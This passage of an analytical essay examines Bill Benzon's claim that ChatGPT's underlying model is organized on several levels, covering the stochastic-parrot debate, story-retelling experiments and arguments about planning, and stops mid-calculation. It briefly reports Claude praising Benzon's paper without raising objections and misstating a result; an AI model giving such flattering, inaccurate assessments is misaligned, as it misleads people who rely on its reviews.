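# Bill Benzon's claim that language models are organized on several levels, not just next-word prediction

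## The descriptions Benzon rejected, and his reasons

Bill Benzon wrote about ChatGPT and the structure of large language models in a set of blog posts and working papers, most of them from the winter of 2022–23. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, at the end of November 2022. Critics already described systems like it as a "stochastic parrot" or "autocomplete on steroids". Both descriptions start from the fact that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Benzon accepted this fact but thought it explained very little. He held that the model under ChatGPT has structure on several levels, from word meanings up to whole stories, and that the ordinary idea of thinking no longer helps to distinguish people from such machines.

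Benzon came to this subject from literary study. In *Hays Tradition*, a bibliography with commentary, Benzon recounts starting a doctorate in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1973 and joining David Hays's research group a year later. Hays was a linguist who had run the RAND Corporation's work on machine translation. The group represented meaning in semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled links join concepts. Benzon (2018) describes half of the 1978 dissertation as a technical exercise in cognitive science. The rest applied the model to literature.

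That history influenced what he saw in ChatGPT. In *The current state of AI* (2022), a post of 13 December, he provisionally concluded that something like a semantic network is latent in language models, then acknowledged that he was predisposed to think so. The post is his first sketch of the levels. The central text is a working paper of 23 January 2023, *ChatGPT intimates a tantalizing future*, which he expanded on 28 January. Several posts and an essay for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily followed in February, and on 3 March he published a second working paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023). He was still making the argument in *The transformer has put us on the shore of a new world* (2026), which reprints the January abstract, though he now doubts that the transformer, the network design behind these models, is here to stay.

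### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The computation uses weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next, and activations, which are temporary values that the network computes from the input text.

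A separate routine then picks a token. According to the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, always picking the most probable token tends to produce flat and sometimes repetitive essays. The routine therefore sometimes picks a lower-ranked token, and the "temperature" setting controls how often. The new token is added to the text, and the computation runs again. Using the finished weights this way is called inference.

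Training comes before that and produces the weights. The network receives a stretch of real text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and incurs a loss that depends on the probability *p* it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln *p*

The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Benzon's essays wrongly describe training as if the network were only told whether each guess was right or wrong. That would provide far less information than the gradient, which reflects how good each guess was and determines how much of the correction goes to each weight.

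Benzon also sometimes treats 175 billion as a count of neurons. It is the number of parameters in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and he uses it for ChatGPT as well. In his post of 19 February 2023, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, he quotes a passage in which the physicist Stephen Wolfram correctly describes millions of neurons with 175 billion weighted connections between them.

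ChatGPT was also fine-tuned on human feedback, a further stage of training in which people rate whole responses and the model is adjusted to make highly rated ones more likely. A reader gave an invented example in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of Benzon's February post, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*. In the example, a model starts a story with "Once" 10% of the time and with "Happy" 5% of the time. Raters prefer the "Once" stories, which are generic, to the "Happy" stories, which try and fail to imitate Tolstoy. After enough rounds of training, the model may start with "Once" 90% of the time. It still produces one token at a time, but its choice of first word now depends on how raters judged the hundreds of words that followed. "Next-token prediction" therefore accurately describes the form of ChatGPT's output but only part of how it was made.

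### The parrot, and Shanahan's warning

"Stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They define a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model can't learn the meanings from training text because the text contains only the forms. In their view, the output reads well because readers supply the coherence themselves. Faced with any text, people reflexively guess at the beliefs and intentions of whoever wrote it, even when nobody did.

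The parrot argument is a claim about meaning. It is compatible with a great deal of statistical structure, so someone could accept every one of Benzon's levels and still hold it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues contrast transformers with older "n-gram" models, which usually predict a word from the five or fewer before it. The "autocomplete" comparison fits those older models better. Bender and her colleagues regard what GPT-3 and similar models learn about linguistic structure as an interesting open question. But two of their phrases go beyond meaning. "Haphazardly" suggests that the model works by pasting scraps together, and their denial that the text rests on "any model of the world" is a claim about the inside of the network, which researchers can check.

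Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, made a more cautious case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to come next in the public body of text. A question about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring has the same form, even though its answer is a fact about a novel. Shanahan distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the first to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which isn't knowledge of a fact about the world. The bare model has no means of checking its words against anything.

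Shanahan does not dismiss language models. In the February 2023 revision of the paper, he writes that a machine that merely cut and pasted fragments of its training text could not solve reasoning problems it had never met, and that the distribution a model represents is "unimaginably complex". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regretted writing that intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction and said he should have written "cast as". His worry is about words such as "belief", which we ordinarily use for creatures that can check whether something is true, for example by looking to see whether a pot is full. He thinks such words fit better as a system gains cameras, tools and a body.

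### Whether the phrase explains anything

Benzon thinks that saying a language model "predicts the next token" doesn't explain how it works. His favourite comparison is with a laptop. Every digital computer runs a fetch-execute cycle, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and fetches the next. Word processors, browsers and printer drivers all run this way, so describing the cycle doesn't explain how any of them works.

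He had worked out a fuller version in *Abstract concepts and metalingual definition* (2022), a post of 16 December. There he borrows an idea from the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, that a complex system needs to be described on several levels. A word processor has a design, a program that implements the design, and voltages in a circuit, and studying the voltages would not reveal how it works. Benzon has himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Programmers wrote the word processor's middle layers, so everyone knows they exist, but nobody wrote any for a language model. The analogy allows for hidden layers of organization in the model but gives no evidence of them.

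Benzon asked on LessWrong what the phrase helps us understand, and one commenter replied that the one-token-at-a-time picture explains why models do better when the prompt asks for the reasoning before the answer. If a problem needs four steps of arithmetic and the answer has to come first, the network must complete all four steps in the computation that produces the answer. If the steps come first, each intermediate result is already in the text, and every later computation can use it as input. Shanahan describes the same effect under its usual name, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples in the prompt improve performance on multi-step problems.

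This is a real prediction, and a more useful one than we could make about a word processor from the fetch-execute cycle, so Benzon's comparison overstates his point. Still, the explanation here comes from the loop, in which output returns as input. The phrase "next-token prediction" doesn't specify what the network computes on each pass or explain why the steps it writes down are so often valid. Benzon seems about right when he says, more modestly, in the LessWrong thread that next-token prediction "puts a kind of boundary" on explanations of the model's workings and does not do much else.

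### Training and what it produces

On 20 December 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen linked to Shanahan's paper on the blog Marginal Revolution, and a commenter, Nabeel Q, objected that Shanahan had confused the training process with the model. Nabeel Q compared training to natural selection, a fairly simple process that produced people. It would be silly, the commenter argued, to say that people who tell jokes and write plays are only optimizing for survival and reproduction. Likewise, a simple training process may produce a very complex network that is hard to understand. Benzon adopted the analogy in February. He thought the confusion between training and model was common among journalists and the public, but he did not accuse Wolfram of it.

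This criticism doesn't apply to Shanahan, whose claim is about the finished model, a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. The model does this at inference too. In his revised paper, Shanahan imagines a model trained from scratch on nothing but human ratings, for a geological length of time. He concludes that it would end up with comparable abilities, and that the resulting model is what matters most. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that training itself uses inference, since the network must make a prediction before the loss can be calculated. Benzon thanked the commenter for the reminder.

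The analogy is also weak because everything a language model puts out has the form of a next-token prediction, while a joke does not have the form of an act of reproduction. It still supports a narrower but good point, that the goal of training does not determine how a network achieves it. A network trained to predict stories might acquire machinery for syntax, for plots, or some mess that corresponds to neither, and nobody can tell which from the loss function. Shanahan allows for this. He finds it plausible that large models acquire fairly general mechanisms for completing patterns, but denies that such mechanisms could make a bare model sensitive to truth.

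### The justice example

Benzon argued that calling language models parrots misses something, and his evidence was how ChatGPT handled abstract concepts. In the December post, he asked it to define justice, then asked what Plato wrote about justice in the *Republic*. He thought the second answer was weak evidence because the web is full of summaries of Plato.

The next day he opened a new session and pasted in a story that ChatGPT had written earlier. In the story, a man rescues people from a burning office tower, but the press and public ignore him and praise a wealthy chief executive who did nothing. Benzon asked whether justice was served. ChatGPT's answer was no, because the rescuer did not get the recognition he deserved. Benzon then asked for a revision in which justice is served. The new version repeats the first three paragraphs word for word, up to the arrival of the fire department.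 After that, the media celebrate the rescuer, and the executive thanks him.

A colleague, Richard Fritzon, had sent Benzon a similar exchange with ChatGPT about charity. Hays used to define charity as doing something nice for someone else without thought of reward. When asked whether it is still charity if the recipient says thank you, ChatGPT said it is, as long as the giver did not give in order to be thanked.

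Benzon concluded that this was no accident, "no stochastic parrots". In the fire story, anyone can verify which paragraphs changed by comparing the two texts, without imagining an author, and the changes begin exactly where the injustice does. Bender, Gebru and colleagues could reply that Benzon supplied the coherence himself, but that does not quite work for this story. Something in the model separated the part of the story that bears on justice from the rest.

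But this is sensitivity to a pattern in text, which is consistent with the parrot argument. It does not show that "justice" means anything to the model, a question on which Benzon has his own view, and it does not rule out prediction. One reader of the February post invoked Occam's razor, arguing that the fact that someone cannot believe next-token prediction would do this is no evidence that something else is going on. When a LessWrong commenter observed that very simple equations, such as the Lorenz system, can behave in complex ways, Benzon asked when anyone had last used the Lorenz system to define justice. His joke does not answer the objection. With only a handful of chosen exchanges and no weaker model for comparison, we cannot tell whether the model has a rich internal structure or is a very good fit to a familiar kind of moral tale.

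### The general reader

Benzon's remaining complaint, as he openly said, is about rhetoric. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion that when "next-token prediction" appears next to "stochastic parrot" or "autocomplete on steroids", a typical reader of *The New York Times* or *The Atlantic* will think of coin flips, monkeys at typewriters, or darts thrown at a dictionary. That picture is certainly wrong, because monkeys hit every key with about equal probability, while training makes the probabilities extremely unequal. He also wrote that people who use the parrot label want to discredit the models as dangerous and evil. That is unfair to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which gives reasons for its criticisms.

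Benzon is guessing that readers picture monkeys; he offers no survey. His opponents fear that the same readers will make the opposite mistake. Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, told a college audience that people cannot help making sense of text and do it by imagining a mind behind it. The deflating phrase may do more good than harm for someone who already treats a chatbot as a confidant, but Benzon's complaint is fair for someone who thinks a chatbot just picks words at random.

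### The label since then

In her talk, Bender repeated the 2021 definition and made it stronger in one respect. Her slides say that the only thing a model learns is which sequence of letters and punctuation is likely to come next. They also say that a chatbot's correct answers are correct "just by chance", which is hard to reconcile with any system that is right far more often than guessing would make it. The slides also announced *The AI Con*, a book by Bender and Alex Hanna, for May 2025. In the same month as the talk, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) found little reason to take a chatbot's claims of consciousness seriously, but judged current models to be "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

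By 2026 people used the label as much to express general disdain as to make a claim about form and meaning. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in the magazine The Argument that AI systems are more than parrots or next-token predictors, partly because of fine-tuning. Commenters replied that fine-tuning only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to those commenters with an argument close to Nabeel Q's. He distinguishes levels of optimization. Evolution shaped the human genome, which built a brain that, according to the theory of predictive coding, learns by predicting its next sensory input. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to sensory prediction. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or their next sensory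 input, and Alexander sees no more reason to expect the inside of a model to look like a guess about tokens. He concedes that the popular comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because it matches next-token prediction with evolution rather than with the brain's own learning rule.

Alexander's levels concern what shaped what, whereas Benzon's concern how a text, and the model that wrote it, are put together. Alexander also has a kind of evidence that Benzon lacked in 2022. Researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a nearly pure case of next-token prediction. The model tracks its position in the line along a helical curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This refutes the idea that next-token prediction must amount to a table of which token tends to follow which. It falls well short of establishing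 Alexander's further suggestion that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world-model and that its processes look like normal thinking, a word Benzon prefers to set aside. Alexander's parallel with the brain also relies on predictive coding, and he calls it close but inexact. He defers the arguments about hallucination and about how tokens differ from sense data to a planned FAQ, and his essay does not address the argument from form and meaning on which the 2021 definition rests.

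## Benzon's levels and the story experiments behind them

Benzon first listed the levels in December 2022, less than two weeks after he began using ChatGPT. He had been asking it to interpret Steven Spielberg's film *Jaws* using the ideas of René Girard, a literary theorist who held that people learn what to desire by copying one another. The answers suggested to him that the model contained latent patterns that came together in response to a prompt. In *The current state of AI* he named at least four levels: word meanings, the syntax that links words in a sentence, patterns of discourse such as taking turns in conversation, and abstract patterns that span whole stories.

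Benzon based the discourse level partly on an observation from the week before. ChatGPT could write a text that alternated between two bodies of material (A, B, A, B) and frame the alternation with a matching opening and ending. He reasoned that this pattern holds between groups of words, whatever the words are, so something in the model must control it separately from the choice of words.

Every later version of his claim infers a structure in the model from a structure in the text. This inference is easy to miss because "level" can mean three things. A text has levels, such as sentences within story segments within a whole story. A network may have levels of organization, meaning functionally distinct structures inside it. And a scientist can describe one system on several levels, from its task down to its machinery. Anyone can find the levels in a text by reading it or choose to describe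 a system on several levels, but whether the network itself is organized that way depends on what is inside ChatGPT. Benzon had no access to the weights, so he had to infer the answer from the stories.

### Syntax in the network, stories on top

*At the most general level, what are transformers doing?* (January 2023) gives a reason to expect levels in the model. Benzon starts from his experience as a writer. An idea for a short blog post seems complete in his head, but he is still writing it three hours later. He thinks a thought is present all at once, spread across many neurons, while language expresses it one word at a time. Phonology, syntax and discourse structure turn the thought into a string, and the listener has to turn the string back into a thought. He proposed that a large enough network, trained on enough of these strings, is forced to develop levels of its own, which he called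 "hyper-layers". They share the same weights and physical layers but do different jobs.

This means a network can lower its loss by learning structure at several scales, but it doesn't show that the network uses a separate mechanism for each scale. The post also says that we won't find the higher structure by looking directly at the model. A day earlier, in *A note about story grammars in ChatGPT* (2023), Benzon had left it to researchers who study the insides of networks to find that structure in the weights. The earlier position is better, because if no inspection of the network could ever reveal a structure, it would be hard to say what it means to claim that the structure exists.

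The note compares the network to the programming language C++ and the story grammar to a word processor written in it. A story grammar is a scheme for what a story contains and in what order. By 28 January Benzon had added sentence syntax as a level between the two. The network was now like assembly language, the code closest to the machine, while syntax was like C++ and story structure was still like the word processor. He asserted that the network implements syntax directly but implements story structure in some "different and somewhat mysterious way", and he admitted that he was speculating.

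For syntax, he could cite evidence from inside a network. Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Linguistic Structure in Artificial Neural Networks Trained by Self-Supervision*, examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, specialized in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Although BERT had not been trained on parse trees, the researchers found a way to transform its word vectors so that the distance between two words roughly matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree.

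BERT learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to GPT-3. Recovering a tree from the vectors also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They found that syntactic attention heads appear abruptly during the training of BERT-style models, and that models prevented from forming them did worse on grammar. Benzon never had this kind of evidence for the story level.

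### From story grammar to story trajectory

Benzon gave up the term "story grammar" in early February 2023 because he saw a flaw in his analogy: "the neural net is all there is". Unlike a word processor, a language model has no layers that anyone designed "from above". Any higher organization in it comes from training.

Designers did specify the higher levels of older story generators. Marie-Laure Ryan's *Story generation then and now* compares ChatGPT with two of these systems. TALE-SPIN simulated characters with goals and plans and tracked the state of their world. MINSTREL worked downward from an author's goals, using schemas for themes. Benzon didn't want to suggest that ChatGPT contains rules like these.

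Benzon defined a story trajectory as a high-level path through activation space, the space of temporary values that the network can compute. In the hero stories ChatGPT wrote for him, the path goes through five regions. They are the opening situation ("Donné", French for "given"), a threat ("Disturb"), the hero's response to it ("Plan"), the confrontation ("Enact"), and the happy result ("Celebrate"). He chose these names for his own analysis and doesn't claim that the network has a module for each. A situation counts as the Donné because of its relation to what follows, not because it occupies a fixed place in the space. Benzon asked for stories that began on an Antarctic iceberg and in the Gobi Desert, and ChatGPT wrote both.

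Benzon put this path in a "175-billion-dimensional space", which confuses weights with activations. There are far fewer activations.

"Trajectory" is less misleading than "grammar", but it commits Benzon to less. A grammar rules out some sequences, but almost any story with a problem and a solution can be described as a path through regions defined by their relations to one another. Benzon recognized this when, after explaining that Disturb must endanger the situation in the Donné, he remarked that he was only explaining the name.

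He also wondered whether ChatGPT needs any account of story structure or just an example to work from. He pointed to induction heads, a type of attention head that researchers at Anthropic identified. In the simplest case, such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. Benzon suggested that retelling a story might be this kind of copying with one element replaced. If so, much of the structure in a retold story comes from the story in the prompt.

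### The unknown middle

In his February essay for 3 Quarks Daily, Benzon returned to Marr and Poggio's levels of description, which Marr illustrated with a cash register. The first level is what the register computes, addition, and why a shop needs it. The second is how the register represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding digits and carrying. The third is the gears or circuits that perform the procedure. Each level only partly determines the others, since different procedures can add the same numbers and different hardware can run the same procedure.

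In Benzon's version, the top level is users' prompts and ChatGPT's responses, and the bottom level is the production of one token after another. He said that we don't know what happens in between. That was a fair description of what was known, but the processes in between might look nothing like a story plan or a set of segments.

Benzon took his candidate for the middle level from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who wrote *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014). Gärdenfors puts a conceptual level between symbols and neural processing, and describes meanings at that level geometrically. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness. "Red" is a region in the space these dimensions form, and similar colours lie close together.

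Benzon connected this to Wolfram's plots of how GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, continued the phrase "The best thing about AI". Wolfram saw no obvious law in the path the text followed, but the likely next words fanned out in a more or less definite direction. Benzon thought it was worth investigating whether such directions might belong to a conceptual space. One difficulty is that Gärdenfors's examples use a few dimensions that people can name, while GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers whose meanings nobody chose.

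### One story, one changed character

Benzon's experiments adapt a method from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. In *The Raw and the Cooked*, Lévi-Strauss works through hundreds of myths, comparing each with another that is almost the same and describing the systematic difference as a transformation. Benzon could generate new stories instead of relying on existing ones. He gave ChatGPT a story and asked for the same story with one character changed, allowing it to make other changes. He took those other changes as evidence of how ChatGPT keeps a story coherent.

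The March paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*, reports 12 experiments. Eight replace Princess Aurora, the heroine of a story that ChatGPT wrote when Benzon asked for one about a hero. The other four make William the Lazy the hero and change his opponent to a witch, a robot, clowns or space aliens. In the companion collection *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023), Benzon mentions that the clowns kill by laughter and the aliens dance calypso.

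William's own story shows the method at its best:

| Segment | Princess Aurora | William the Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Donné | A gentle princess has a beautiful singing voice. | The hero is lazy. |
| Disturb | A dragon terrorizes the kingdom, and no knight or soldier can defeat it. | The dragon is still the threat. |
| Plan | Aurora sets out herself and travels for days through cold and snow. | William leaves the dragon to his knights. |
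| Enact | Aurora sings until the dragon is calm. | The knights deal with the dragon while William offers guidance from his castle. |
| Celebrate | The people hail Aurora as a champion. | The kingdom is safe, and William has stayed lazy. |

Benzon supplied William's laziness, but ChatGPT produced a lazy man's response to the dragon, which changed both the Plan and the Enact segments. If the program had only swapped names, William would have gone out into the snow. The knights, who appear in Aurora's story only as people who fail to defeat the dragon, do the work of dealing with it in William's.

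Benzon saw the same thing in Henry the Eloquent, who calms the dragon by talking. Another of his January trials weakens this evidence. When he replaced Aurora with someone called only "Eliezer", Eliezer also talked to the dragon. ChatGPT may simply replace singing with talking when the hero is a man.

When the new hero was called XP-708-DQ, ChatGPT made the character a robot, although the prompt didn't specify one. In one version, a witch who casts spells replaced the dragon. In another, the whole story became science fiction, with aliens in spaceships attacking a galaxy "far, far away".

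Benzon also turned Aurora into a giant chocolate milkshake. In the first retelling, the dragon became a heatwave that melted desserts, and the knights became ice cream and cakes. Benzon tried again to see whether ChatGPT would do the same thing and said it had, but the second retelling only partly matched the first. Snacks and treats again replaced the knights, while the threat was now a monster that ruined everyone's mood, and the milkshake calmed it by pouring syrup. In the March paper's version, the threat is an erupting volcano.

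Benzon concludes that the story changes roughly in proportion to how different the new character is from the old one. Prince Harry needs few changes, while a robot or a milkshake needs many. This is plausible, but Benzon judged it by eye. The milkshake stories differ a good deal from one another even though the character is the same, so a proper test would first measure how much retellings vary with the same prompt.

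Some trials failed. When Benzon put an "unaligned" robot into the source story as the villain, ChatGPT wrote about a dragon instead, and on the next try about a dark sorceress. He suspected that it had lost track of which character filled which role. ChatGPT used the robot only after he moved it from the story into the instruction.

In the most famous result, on 17 January, ChatGPT declined to tell a story with a colorless green idea as its hero, explaining that such an idea has no properties a story could use. The phrase comes from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless. Benzon thought ChatGPT had distinguished possible heroes from impossible ones. When he asked again on 12 February, it told such stories without trouble, including a realistic one about Chomsky's work. Because the refusal disappeared in under four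 weeks, it is poor evidence about what the model can represent, and it may have been due to fine-tuning or chance.

### Stories without a model to copy

A larger problem with the retelling experiments is that the prompt includes Aurora's story, which has five paragraphs, one for each segment. ChatGPT can copy that structure, so we don't need a story trajectory in the weights to explain why a retelling has the same five segments in the same order. The experiments are better evidence about how ChatGPT adapts details to a character than about where the story's overall shape comes from.

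Stories that Benzon elicited without a source story avoid this problem. He had more than 300 stories of all kinds by March 2023, when the linguistics blog Language Log published *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*. The prompt "Tell me a story" kept producing stories about Jack, a beanstalk and a giant. He said that none of the 100 to 200 stories he had from that prompt and "Tell me a story about a hero" were sad.

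One commenter replied that people write fairy tales with happy endings and ChatGPT reassembles them. Another credited templates and further training on top of the language model. Benzon agreed that the pattern ultimately comes from people, but he was asking how the model keeps to it while producing one token at a time. The first objection doesn't answer that question, because it explains only where the pattern came from. The second is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings and Benzon had no untuned version to compare it with.

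These stories also show how flexible his labels are. In *ChatGPT about Jack, a pumpkin, Aurora, Merlin, a cat, magic mushrooms, and space aliens* (2023), he starts from a four-paragraph story about Jack and a dragon, and puts Plan and Enact together in the third paragraph. In a retelling with a magic pumpkin, he fits the first four segments into the first paragraph, finds a shortened Celebrate in the next sentence, and then counts a second Enact. He calls the ending a modified Celebrate "for the moment". This flexibility makes it hard to say which story would count against the scheme. Benzon assigned all the labels himself, so we also don't know whether another reader would divide the stories in the same places.

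In October 2023 Benzon prompted ChatGPT with the single word "story". He collected ten stories in one session and ten more in separate sessions. Nineteen of the twenty were fairy tales in which someone goes out into the world and brings back something that helps the community. In the exception, a girl called Lily meets an artist, and they make chalk drawings around the city. Benzon took the form the nineteen shared to be ChatGPT's prototype of a story, abstracted from all the stories in its training data.

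This is better evidence for structure in the trained model than any of the 12 retellings, because the prompt contains no plot. But we still can't tell from it how much of the prototype comes from fine-tuning.

Benzon had also expected more variety within the single session, since ChatGPT could take its earlier stories into account. Two of the ten protagonists in that session were called Elara, compared with five of the ten from separate sessions. He rightly called this a quick and dirty check, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three if the names were divided randomly between the two groups.

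### Nested probabilities

In the March paper, Benzon tries to connect all this to next-token prediction. He conjectures that ChatGPT draws its tokens from a nested hierarchy of probability distributions, in which the story as a whole limits what can happen, each segment limits it further, and each sentence limits it further still.

The likely next words change when Aurora's story moves from the princess to the dragon. The first paragraph describes the princess's kindness, golden hair and voice, so words for looks and character are likely there and "dragon" is unlikely. Then a new paragraph starts with "One day", and threats become likely. A dragon is still more likely than an alien fleet because the setting is a fairy tale, and after "a terrible" the syntax makes a noun or another adjective likely.

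We can write the segment part of this as a sum over all the segments the story might be in:

P(next token) = Σ P(segment) × P(next token | segment)

Every probability here also depends on the text so far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "dragon" has a probability of 0.001 in the Donné and 0.1 in Disturb. If the chance that Disturb has begun is 2%, the overall probability of "dragon" is about 0.003. If the new paragraph and its first words raise that chance to 95%, the probability of "dragon" rises to about 0.095.

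But this equation holds for any way of dividing up a text, sensible or not. The conjecture describes how ChatGPT works only if the network computes something that corresponds to the current segment and uses it to choose words. The network might instead respond directly to cues such as a paragraph break followed by "One day", and the stories could come out the same. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find a signal for the segment in the activations, change it, and see whether the story moves to the next segment early. Benzon couldn't do this from a chat window. He also thinks the start of a story fixes the distribution for the rest of it, which is close to saying that ChatGPT has a plan.

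### Later versions

Benzon kept working on the idea, increasingly in conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In a working paper from February 2025, the two discuss how a text constrains its next step tightly from word to word and more loosely from paragraph to paragraph. Benzon drew on his earlier work on Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, in which mentions of the character Kurtz rise and fall periodically and an unusually long paragraph introduces him. The paper suggests that a model might store structure at different scales somewhat as a hologram does. Benzon described these as early thoughts.

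Later that month he asked Claude to assess the March 2023 paper and posted the result as *Claude 3.7 evaluates my paper on story variations in ChatGPT* (2025). He said he had more or less stopped submitting to journals and found it hard to get a fair review. Claude praised the paper's "cleverly designed experimental framework" and raised no objection about sample size or the source story, so its assessment is no substitute for a critical reader's.

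Claude's review also discusses the paper's three "strata". The phenomenon is the text that goes in and comes out, the matrix is the layer of probability distributions, and the engine is the transformer. In another conversation, *From grokking to a mature science of and an engineering discipline* (2026), Claude points out that these differ from Marr's levels because they are supposed to be parts of the system's own organization. Benzon therefore has to show that the matrix exists, rather than just name it.

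Claude also finds in the paper a conjecture that ChatGPT computes the difference between two characters as a vector and applies it to the whole story. This would extend a well-known result with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". Claude calls ChatGPT's refusal to tell a story about a colorless green idea the paper's most important result, a precise measurement of the boundary of possible stories. But almost three years before Claude wrote this, Benzon had reported that ChatGPT told such stories after first refusing.

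Benzon's short contribution to the 2026 conversation states his conjecture more clearly than the original did. He argues that a new paragraph usually takes up a new topic, which needs a different set of tokens, so a model has to learn on several levels how the distribution of tokens shifts. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) independently describes something similar in human readers, who first infer the topic and purpose of a text, then the function of the section and paragraph, and finally the grammar that determines the next word. This supports Benzon's picture of texts and their readers, but it does not show how a network handles the same structure.

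Claude drew a testable prediction from his remark, based on "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. If something similar happens at each level of a text, models should learn phrases first, then sentences, then paragraphs and larger structures, perhaps with a sudden improvement at each stage. The abrupt appearance of syntactic heads in BERT-style models fits the sentence stage. Neither Benzon nor Claude cites a comparable result for paragraphs or whole stories.

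## Whether a model that writes one token at a time can have a plan

Stephen Wolfram said in a video that ChatGPT writes one word at a time and "doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen". Benzon disagreed on 19 February 2023 in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, writing that a story trajectory looked like a global plan to him. He meant a loose plan that sets general conditions for what must happen in a story without specifying its words.

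Benzon compared ChatGPT's storytelling to a jazz solo. When he improvises on "A Night in Tunisia", he doesn't know which notes he will play, but he knows when the solo will end, because by convention the number of choruses is settled at the start. His notes therefore depend on the coming end as well as on what he has already played. He thought ChatGPT likewise "knows" where a story is going when it writes "Once upon a time".

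He also pictured the trajectory as a valley in an "attractor landscape". An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. The essay published by the Wolfram Institute uses the idea to explain how a network reads handwriting, where it has to send all the different 2s to one place and all the 1s to another. In Benzon's version, ChatGPT enters the story valley at one end and moves through to the other. The picture fits how similar his stories were, but it doesn't establish whether anything about the ending is present at the beginning, because a ball can roll to the bottom of a valley without representing the bottom.

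Benzon found some support in Wolfram's point that every new token requires a calculation with all the weights, which looked "global" to him. One commenter answered that the model uses the same parameters for every word. The calculation is just as global when the model finishes a phone number.

### The objections on LessWrong

One of several objections from readers of the LessWrong copy of *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* was that the model has no state apart from the text so far, while a jazz player has thoughts besides the notes. If the model makes a plan at "Once upon a", it has to make one again at "Once upon a time", and the second plan could be quite different.

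The same commenter asked Benzon to imagine writing the first half of a typical ChatGPT story himself and letting ChatGPT finish it. ChatGPT would presumably finish it in the usual way, although it had planned none of the first half. Benzon asked in reply why ChatGPT, having read the first half, couldn't complete the story according to its plan. His reply is reasonable, since a novelist who takes over a colleague's unfinished manuscript also makes a plan from someone else's pages. The thought experiment shows that a well-formed story doesn't prove there was a plan from the first word, but the model could still form one when it takes over.

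Another commenter proposed a harder case, in which a user asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, say "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The commenter believed that ChatGPT has chosen no number when it says "Ready", and that different questions would lead to different numbers. Someone replied that stories are different because the user adds nothing after the story starts, so the prompt determines the whole story in advance if the model always takes the most probable token. That is true, but the prompt can determine the ending without anything in the network representing that ending.

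Others pointed out that ChatGPT isn't a pure next-token predictor, because fine-tuning rewards whole responses. That doesn't show that the model has a plan either, since fine-tuning may just have made it more likely to choose first words that usually led to good endings.

### What the network carries forward

The claim that the model starts "from scratch" at each token is misleading. In a transformer like GPT-3, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When "time" follows "Once upon a", the activations for the first three words are the same as before, so in practice programs cache them instead of recomputing them. The attention layers then use them to compute the activations for the new token.

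During training, an error in a late prediction also changes the weights that produced the earlier activations, so the activations at "Once" can come to hold information that doesn't help predict "upon" but is useful a hundred words later. One commenter described each position as having two tasks, to predict the next token and to generate information for later ones. That information could include something like a plan. The objectors were still right that the model could work out again from the text anything it carries forward.

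### The chain rule

Another commenter thought that an elementary rule of probability almost fully explains why the output looks planned. The chain rule gives the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of stories begin with "Once" and that 90% of those end in a celebration. Treating the ending as a single step:

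P(Once and celebration) = P(Once) × P(celebration | Once) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

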